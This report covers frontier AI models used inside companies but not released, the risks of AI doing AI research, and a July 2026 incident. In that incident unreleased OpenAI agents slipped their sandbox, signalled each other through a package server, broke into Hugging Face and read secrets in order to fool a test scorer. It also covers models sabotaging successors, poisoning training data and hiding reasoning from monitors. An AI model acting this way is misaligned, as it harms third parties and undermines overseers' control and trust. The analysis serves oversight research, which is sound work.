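# Oversight of frontier AI models that are used inside companies but never publicly released

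## What is an internally deployed model, and why would a company never release it?

An internally deployed AI model is one that its developer uses for in-house work, such as writing code, running experiments, or producing training data for the next model. Most such models reach customers weeks or months later. A few go only to chosen partners, and some may never leave the company. The developers discussed here are the few that build the most capable ("frontier") models, mainly Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

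A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers, first on a huge body of text and other data (pretraining) and then in further rounds that make the model a usable assistant (post-training). Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as code execution, files and networks. An agent asked to fix a bug reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again, perhaps for hours and with nobody watching.

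Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training, and staff can start using one before training ends if it is good enough. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the company used to give staff access to a snapshot once tests during training suggested it was ready. Meanwhile, the developer runs evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and often gives outside testers access for a few days or weeks. Its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability, guides what happens next. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card, which reports its tests and safeguards. By then, staff have usually been using the model for some time.

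### Two definitions

The word "deployment" is confusing here because many people use it to mean release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for instance, equates deployment decisions with releasing a system as a model, an application or a service. Under that definition, nothing a company does with a model before release counts as deployment.

Writers on internal deployment reject that usage but disagree about what should replace it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the testing group Apollo Research, counts a system as internally deployed when its developer makes it available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but adds that the system must be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. *What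 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the exclusivity condition and defines internal deployment by whether the model performs "privileged tasks" inside the company. These tasks materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They include AI research, machine learning engineering, training data, evaluations, safety research and the upkeep of core systems.

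The two definitions classify Mythos Preview differently. Anthropic's staff began using the model on February 24, 2026, and on April 7 the company announced it and offered it to a limited set of partners. Under the exclusive definition, it was internally deployed for those six weeks, or possibly less, since Anthropic also shared early versions with some outside pilot users. A rule based on that definition would have stopped covering the model by April 7, even though Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated the same day, described it as widely deployed inside the company across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards.

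Charnock and colleagues' definition, which is based on privileged tasks, covers Mythos Preview both before and after April 7. It would not have covered the model if only Anthropic's lawyers had used it, or if the weights had been left unused on a server, though the weights would have been just as worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues accept this, propose the separate term "unreleased models" for such cases, and argue that in practice a model available only to its developer will very likely be used for privileged tasks anyway. That is probably right for coding and research models, but less obviously so for some of the uses that worry Kwon and Casper, such as a system that analyses users' behaviour with full access to their data. Such a system could be powerful and hidden without doing any AI research.

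*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes a position in between. It covers unreleased models as well as internal versions of public models that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

Most of the dangers depend on what a model does and what it can access inside the company, and a public launch changes neither. The wider sense of internal deployment is therefore more useful. In that sense, it means putting a model to work inside the organization that built it, whether or not anyone outside can use it. An unreleased model is one that the public cannot use, whether or not the developer plans to release it later. An internal-only model is an unreleased model that the developer never intends to release. Mythos Preview was unreleased after April 7, but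 it was not internal-only, because partners had access to it.

### How the copy inside differs from the copy outside

The public uses a model through a metered and logged interface. The developer has trained that copy to refuse harmful requests and has usually added filters. The copy cannot access the developer's own machines.

Each of these can change when a model is used inside the company. Stix and colleagues explained why in April 2025, though they acknowledged that their reasoning was speculative. Developers add safeguards at particular stages, so staff may use a model before it has them. Safeguards also often reduce capability, which gives staff a reason to do without them. And companies face less commercial pressure from customers and reputation to make a product safe when its users are employees. Stix and colleagues also distinguished three levels of permission. A model may be able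 to read material such as the codebase or details of the company's own oversight, to write new code, and to execute, which could include merging that code into the company's repository without an engineer's approval. They knew of no public evidence on how far any company had gone in granting these permissions.

Kwon and Casper were more definite nine months later, describing internal systems that can launch training runs and write to experimental code. They also pointed to a difference in what human users can do: an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request), change the model's tools, or chain it to other models so that one directs the rest.

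Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview has since confirmed much of the conjecture about permissions, at least for one company. Staff used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, in some settings without frequent human interaction, and in applications that used the company's computing resources. The model had no permission to manage access controls. But Anthropic concluded that it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the report, and that limits on permissions alone could not rule out any of the routes to harm.

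The clearest comparison of safeguards comes from a later release, in which two configurations share the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, describes both. Fable 5 went on general release. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Anthropic's staff had already used it extensively before release. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model answers instead, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release. The classifier for AI development covers subjects such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, so the public got the older model on some of the subjects where an AI company would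 most want help.

The helpful-only model is further from the public version because it lacks the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers have good reason to keep one. If a model refuses to help somebody make a biological weapon, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped, so testers need a version that will try. Anthropic used helpful-only snapshots of both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in its biological tests, and found that the Mythos 5 version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks. Both Stix and colleagues and Kwon and Casper describe such versions as standard research tools inside frontier companies, which means they are kept where employees can reach them.

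### How long before anyone outside hears of it

For a few models there is a known interval between first internal use and announcement.

GPT-4 is the oldest good example. OpenAI had it internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023, according to Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's own publications. Anthropic may have held back a model for just as long a little earlier. Stix and colleagues cite a journalist's account in which an employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, but this relies on one person's judgement of what counts as equally capable.

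Much more is on record about Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually strong, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use. During the review, it restricted the model to a small testing group and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding assistant. Alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, and research leadership looked at the results before allowing wider use. Internal use began on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided against general release. The announcement came 42 days after staff got access. Anthropic was still developing the model for some of that time, as staff had first received an early version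 and the company changed the training several times afterwards.

The available dates for GPT-5 don't show that the period of internal-only use is getting shorter. Delaney and colleagues write that it has shortened since GPT-4, and give three weeks of outside safety testing for GPT-5 as the example. But three weeks is how long METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent on its tests, not how long OpenAI's own staff had been using the model. Delaney and colleagues concede in a note that internal testing may have lasted longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model drew up and its author, miclchen, spot-checked, puts METR's first access at July 10, 2025 and the release at August 7. A working snapshot of GPT-5 therefore existed at least four weeks before release, but these sources don't give the date when OpenAI's staff began using the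 model.

### Reasons to hold a model back

Some models stay internal for the ordinary reason that a company built them for its own use. For example, Meta used a tool called TestGen-LLM only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. A company needs a stronger reason to withhold a general-purpose frontier model, because releasing one brings in a great deal of money. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) put the revenue that Anthropic was giving up by not releasing Mythos Preview in the billions.

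A company might keep a model internal to gain an advantage in research. Stix and colleagues argue that the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company is that of its AI researchers. A model that could do their work might turn hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions, which would be worth far more than the income from selling access. If the first company to reach human-level AI also takes most of the market, a lead gained this way would reinforce itself.

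This is a strong argument for using a model internally, but it is incomplete as an argument for withholding one, because a company can sell a model and use it too. It supports withholding only if selling the model would damage the company's own research, most plausibly by helping rivals. Competitors could buy access to a strong model and use it to speed up their own research, or train their models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Delaney and colleagues expect this risk to make companies more reluctant to release models that materially speed up AI research, which would widen the gap between what exists and what the public can see.

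A company may be able to avoid the choice by releasing a model but blocking the uses that would most help competitors, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic says it uses classifiers on frontier development because it does not want to accelerate other developers who may lack matching safeguards. The classifiers also protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each reason mattered, and Anthropic may also find it hard to say.

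Cost is the least documented motive. Chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so a very large model might be worth more to its owner in internal use than on sale, though this is an inference. The only cost figures that Stix and colleagues give, taken from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, suggest the opposite. Training GPT-4 cost roughly $40 million, while answering a query with the trained model costs a few cents. At those prices, a company gains by serving as many people as possible. However, agents that run for hours need far more computing than a single query, so this may no longer hold.

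The remaining reason to withhold a model is danger, and Mythos Preview is a documented case. Anthropic said it held the model back from general release largely because of its skill at cyberattacks. The same abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws would help attackers exploit them, so the company limited access to organizations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic noted that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The later release of Fable 5 also fits this explanation. Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as a model modestly stronger than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, and Anthropic put it on general release nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, once it had classifiers to restrict those abilities.

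Still, a company that withholds a model because it is dangerous also keeps the research advantage. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, it could use the model throughout those weeks and its competitors could not. Safety and competitive motives often lead to the same decision, so a company's behaviour alone will rarely show which one it acted on.

These are all reasons to hold back a finished model that a company might otherwise have sold, but a company can also plan from the start to sell nothing until it has built its final product. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, has announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI well beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep every model it builds before then internal, including any that others would call human-level.

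### The Axios report of November 2026

Until late 2026, the idea that leading companies might stop releasing their best models was mostly a forecast. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, an article for the news site Axios, that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were now debating it. Her sources are more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal discussions.

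According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released, and many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give human monitors a misleading version of it. Staff are arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some want to stop training new models altogether, while others think the problems are fixable. Researchers also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

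Some of these claims are better supported than others. There is evidence beyond the anonymous sources that stronger unreleased models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased models were involved in the intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The claims about containment, hidden reasoning and staff opinion rest on the unnamed sources. "Many employees" could mean a large minority or a few vocal teams, and alarmed employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but they may not represent employees as a whole.

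OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent delay in training a new model. Neither spokesperson disputed that the gap between internal and public models is wide.

Mills also describes an arrangement, favoured by some in the field, in which the strongest models would remain inside the companies and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science or mathematics built on them. This would address several of the motives above, since rivals could not easily copy the model and criminals could not rent it, while the company would still have something to sell. Only the developers would have direct access to the most capable systems. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model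 internal doesn't make it safe."

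## What can go wrong when AI models do a company's AI research?

A growing share of the work that unreleased models do inside a company is building the next model. Using AI models for the research and engineering that produce later ones is called automated AI R&D. Unlike a bug in a billing system, which stops causing wrong bills once somebody fixes the code, a fault that a model introduces into a training pipeline may end up in the weights of a successor that then takes over the same job.

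People worry about three dangers. A model could damage its successors, accidentally or deliberately. Agents could produce research faster than people can check it. And a company's private models could become far more capable than its public ones without anyone outside the company noticing.

### How a fault passes from one model to the next

Training a frontier model takes a large body of software, which loads the data, splits the work across many chips and adjusts the weights. Agents now write and repair much of this software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own research, describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. An agent with that access could also introduce a fault, such as one that silently drops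 some kinds of document from the training data or weakens a stage of safety training. This would be harder to notice than a crash, because the training run could still finish. Companies reuse their code, so the fault could affect every model they train until somebody finds it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that removing a flaw from a trained model means training it again, and that the developer may never detect the flaw.

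Models also write some of the text their successors learn from, and they build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. If a model habitually overstates its confidence, its examples will too, and a successor trained on thousands of them will pick up the habit even though no single example looks wrong. A misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) could instil such habits on purpose. Delaney and colleagues list pretraining text, practice tasks and alignment data among the things it could poison. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which internal models are related to which public ones, partly because this makes it easier to trace behaviour across generations.

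When agents run experiments, they influence which techniques go into the next model. An agent can make a technique look better than it is by tuning it more carefully than the alternative, or by reporting one lucky run. The research team then makes a bad decision, and nobody will find the error by reading the next model's code. A misaligned model would have a particular reason to distort research on monitoring or controlling models like itself. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could unknowingly use "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue their own goals, for this research, or even replace its safety researchers with them.

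Grading may be the step where small faults spread most easily. In much of post-training, a model's answers are scored, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If another model does the scoring, the new model is trained to satisfy that model's preferences. This can pass on faults even without bad intent. Language models tend to favour their own output when they grade text, and a grader with that bias would reward the new model for resembling it. Models also grade evaluations, so the same bias could affect both the training and the tests meant to catch the problem.

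Finally, models review changes before they go into the company's code. Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer, and estimates from a retrospective test that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because good engineers had missed those bugs. But if the author and the reviewer are copies of one model, they may miss the same problems, and a misaligned reviewer could approve flaws that a misaligned author had planted.

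Accidents and sabotage need different defences. Broad testing will find many accidental faults because they can occur anywhere, but a saboteur would choose places that nobody tests. However, a planted fault has to survive further training, later tests and researchers who question odd results, and the saboteur cannot be sure how changing the data will affect a future model. Accidental faults are certain to occur, as they do in all software, while sabotage that lasts over several generations of models is still a hypothesis. Anthropic takes it seriously enough to describe a future in which today's rare misalignment compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

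### When agents write more than people can read

Even well-behaved agents make mistakes that somebody has to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap just by producing more work to check.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team has 100 hours a week for code review and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, so the team can review 20,000 lines a week. Agents start by writing exactly that much, and their output doubles every four months. There is one serious fault in every 10,000 lines, and a reviewer who reads the faulty line notices the fault four times out of five.

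| Month | Lines written per week | Share people can read | Faults written | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 100% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 50% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 25% | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 160,000 | 12.5% | 16 | 1.6 | 14.4 |

Output rises eightfold over the year, but missed faults rise 36-fold. The reviewers are as skilled as before and catch the same number of faults each week. To keep missed faults at their original level, the agents would have to introduce one thirty-sixth as many faults per line.

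There are cheaper ways to improve these numbers. An AI reviewer that caught a third of what people missed would bring the last figure down from 14.4 to 9.6. People could also spend their hours on the eighth of the code where a fault would do the most harm, though this works better against accidents than against a saboteur who knows which eighth they read. Chan and colleagues add that automation can narrow the gap. Agents leave far more detailed logs than human researchers do, and a company can monitor them more continuously than any employee would accept. Researchers who no longer write code also have more time to supervise, though the company could have them start more experiments instead.

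In at least one company, people review only a small fraction of the AI agents' work that automated monitoring flags. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee the agents and where the computing power goes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on those figures, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look. About 50 of them, or one in 2,000, are ranked most urgent and go to a person. That may be enough if the automated ranking is very good, but the count alone doesn't show how good it is.

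Evidence from open-source projects is similar. Bodkin and colleagues examined code review in AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with traces of AI use and by 54% on other changes. The share of changes that received a formal human review held up much better, at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. So people still approve the work but comment on it less. Comments per line is a crude measure, since padded code would lower it even if reviewers paid just as much attention, and open-source volunteers work differently from staff at a frontier company. But some staff at frontier companies describe something similar. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and an Anthropic employee spoke of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have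 no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each say that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. AI wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research showing that such estimates by developers can be too high.

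Measuring who does the work is more informative than counting lines of code. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. IT之家 reports that the share had been under 1% in February, and that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude itself investigated how staff carried out the sampled tasks, and a separate Claude judge decided how automated each one was. The rise is too large to attribute to a lenient judge, but the exact share is less reliable.

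These figures are one company's view of itself, whereas a benchmark can compare models with people under fixed conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to test whether models can choose good experiments, which is part of what researchers call taste. It has eight open-ended problems, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always wrote and ran the code, so that a model could not score higher just by being better at programming. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or after 120 hours in total.

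Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budgets. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature first, barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the best models had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months since then.

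That is strong evidence that models can run a well-defined research project efficiently, but weaker evidence about research in general, because every problem came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating, so models are reaching the expert's score much sooner, but their lead over it is not growing at the same rate.

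The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. A company that adopted findings like the model's without checking them would base part of its next model's training recipe on random variation.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would give a fuller picture than any benchmark. Some measure how much of the research is automated, such as how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing rather than people, and which actions agents may take without approval. Others measure oversight. For example, a company could order a model to sabotage an experiment in a controlled setting and count how often its monitoring detects the sabotage, or recheck AI-written work and record how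 many defects got past different levels of review. No single measure is enough, because more AI involvement in major decisions might be fine if defects were falling but alarming if they were rising.

Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on automation, but that these figures don't measure whether staff understand what the agents have built. They also note that neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. They suggest an oral examination, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, development of that piece would stop. Nobody has tried this at a frontier company. Charnock and colleagues ask for a simpler measure, the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews.

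### How fast the loop can run

If each model helps to build a better one, progress might compound. In the full version of this, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that this may never happen, but it expects AI development to become substantially automated while people still set the direction. Some academics think even this is overstated. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, attributed talk of recursive self-improvement to a "hype train".

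The sceptics' best argument is that bottlenecks limit how much agents can speed up research. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project takes 100 days and agents can do 80 days of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 28 days, so it is 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, it would still take 20 days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into it, with human code review as the new bottleneck. The remaining days also include waiting for experiments to finish, which faster coding does not shorten. More chips would help, but they take time to make.

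Chan and colleagues find at least some speed-up plausible, but say a shortage of computing power could dampen it. Anthropic says chip production or the power grid may turn out to be the real constraint. Even if AI systems come to build their own successors, it expects the pace to depend on how much computing power they have or how fast they find more efficient methods. Automated researchers would be looking for better algorithms, so a shortage of chips for ever larger training runs would not by itself stop the loop, but a shortage of chips for experiments would slow it. The TasteVal result matters because a model that needs half the computing power to reach a finding helps that kind of work as much as a chip that runs twice as fast.

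It is harder to say how much judgment models have. In the TasteVal transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely dropped an idea partway, while the human experts typically changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn think that models have improved mainly at tuning and at moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. Anthropic gave models the start of real research sessions and had a separate Claude judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. When the researcher had gone off course, Mythos Preview's proposal was judged better 64% of the time. When the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for safety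 research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but they found none among the human experts' submissions either. Most progress in AI is incremental, as Anthropic argues, so a system that only tries, measures and adjusts could still speed it up a great deal, though it would depend on people to choose the problems. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude agents had recovered 97% of a performance gap on an open problem in AI safety, where two researchers had recovered 23%. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

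People who agree on how much AI raises staff productivity still disagree about how much that speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. A true fourfold gain would therefore have brought Anthropic most of the way to doubling by Redwood's estimate, but made only a modest difference by Anthropic's. Both estimates are guesses about how labour and computing combine in research, which nobody has measured well.

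Forecasts are uncertain for the same reason. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that a trend measured on one chip also holds for research on a whole company's computing cluster. Current evidence supports a real speed-up in coding and well-defined experiments, but it does not yet show how much faster the whole research process is going.

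### A gap that outsiders cannot see

The speed of the loop also determines how far a company's internal models can get ahead of its public ones during a delay before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement. Anthropic says that the length of task models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, which is an increase of about 27% in 42 days. If the doubling time fell to one month, task length would grow by a factor of 2.6 in the same period. The gap between internal and public models would therefore grow even if the company hid nothing and kept the same release schedule.

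A wide gap between a company's internal and public models does harm even if the internal models work perfectly. It makes them more attractive to thieves, according to Delaney and colleagues. Governments and other institutions, which already take years to respond to a new technology, would be preparing for the public models while much stronger ones existed. Stix and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues, also worry about how much power the gap would give the few people in charge.

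Outsiders cannot easily tell from the models they can use whether AI is speeding up a company's AI research. Public benchmarks can show the same acceleration whether it comes from automated research or from a new training method. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on the group's index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That change came around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering, well before agents were leading much of any company's research.

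Even with extensive access to a company, outside reviewers may not be able to publish their evidence or be sure what it means. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

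## What happened when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face?

Outsiders usually learn about a company's unreleased models when the company chooses to describe them, but in July 2026 they learned about one because it had broken into another company's servers. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in its own research environment. Without being told to, hundreds of the agents joined an attack over the internet on Hugging Face, which runs the leading public repository of AI models and datasets, and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from end to end on their own.

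Two models powered the agents. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. The other was an internal-only research model that was trained to be unusually persistent and used by a small number of OpenAI staff. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

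The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each problem, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

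### Warnings before the break-in

Agents had been getting around those limits for two months. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI traced the first message between agents to May 12. An agent in training lacked a file it needed for its task, so it left a request on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and began using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. OpenAI did not name the team in the report or explain whom the team told.

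In the same month, more than six weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login credentials that users of the site had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

On June 27, a day after agents gained administrator control of the package server, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, an explanation that was largely correct. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, and the agents' activity continued.

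It grew so heavy that the package server failed late on July 4. The next day responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and rebuilt it with tighter controls, which happened to erase the message board. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. JFrog is the first outsider in OpenAI's chronology to be told about any part of the incident. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again.

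OpenAI's staff or tools detected the problem three times before the attack on Hugging Face: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Staff saw the message board on the first two occasions, but the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that it existed or why communication between agents mattered. Detection worked at least some of the time, but what staff had seen of the agents' behaviour did not reach the people handling the security incident. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

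### Who found out, and when

The agents had set up a new message board by July 8. On July 10 one of them found and shared 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also used other people's accounts on four other online services.

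Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent system and gives two possibilities for the model behind it: a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither possibility involved a leading developer's own safety test. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI had switched off such filters on the attacking agents for the test.

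On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own role later, after agents had attacked its systems too. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets (keys, passwords and similar credentials) from OpenAI's own store, including some that belonged to its security monitoring. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed elsewhere, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

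OpenAI therefore didn't learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until nine days after the break-in began, and it found out by following an alert about a different target. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, since its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account, including one from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI changed its description of the main model in an update on July 28, saying it was an internal-only research prototype that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI also said it had since deactivated and encrypted the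 model and restricted researchers' access to it. On July 29 OpenAI shut down one more snapshot from the same family, which it had missed.

Fortune (2026) noted that the change of wording addressed a worry about OpenAI's products, because the first announcement could have meant that the model was about to go on sale. The corrected description is less reassuring for oversight, because an internal-only model may never get a system card, and the public might never have heard of this one without the break-in.

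OpenAI also said in its July 28 update that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, but this statement covered only Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on a second internal-only model had regained administrator control of its package server on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model was from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra.

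OpenAI staff first described the May events publicly on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, ten weeks after the internal team had noticed them.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The outside reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any problem without solving it, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents gained nothing by the attack.

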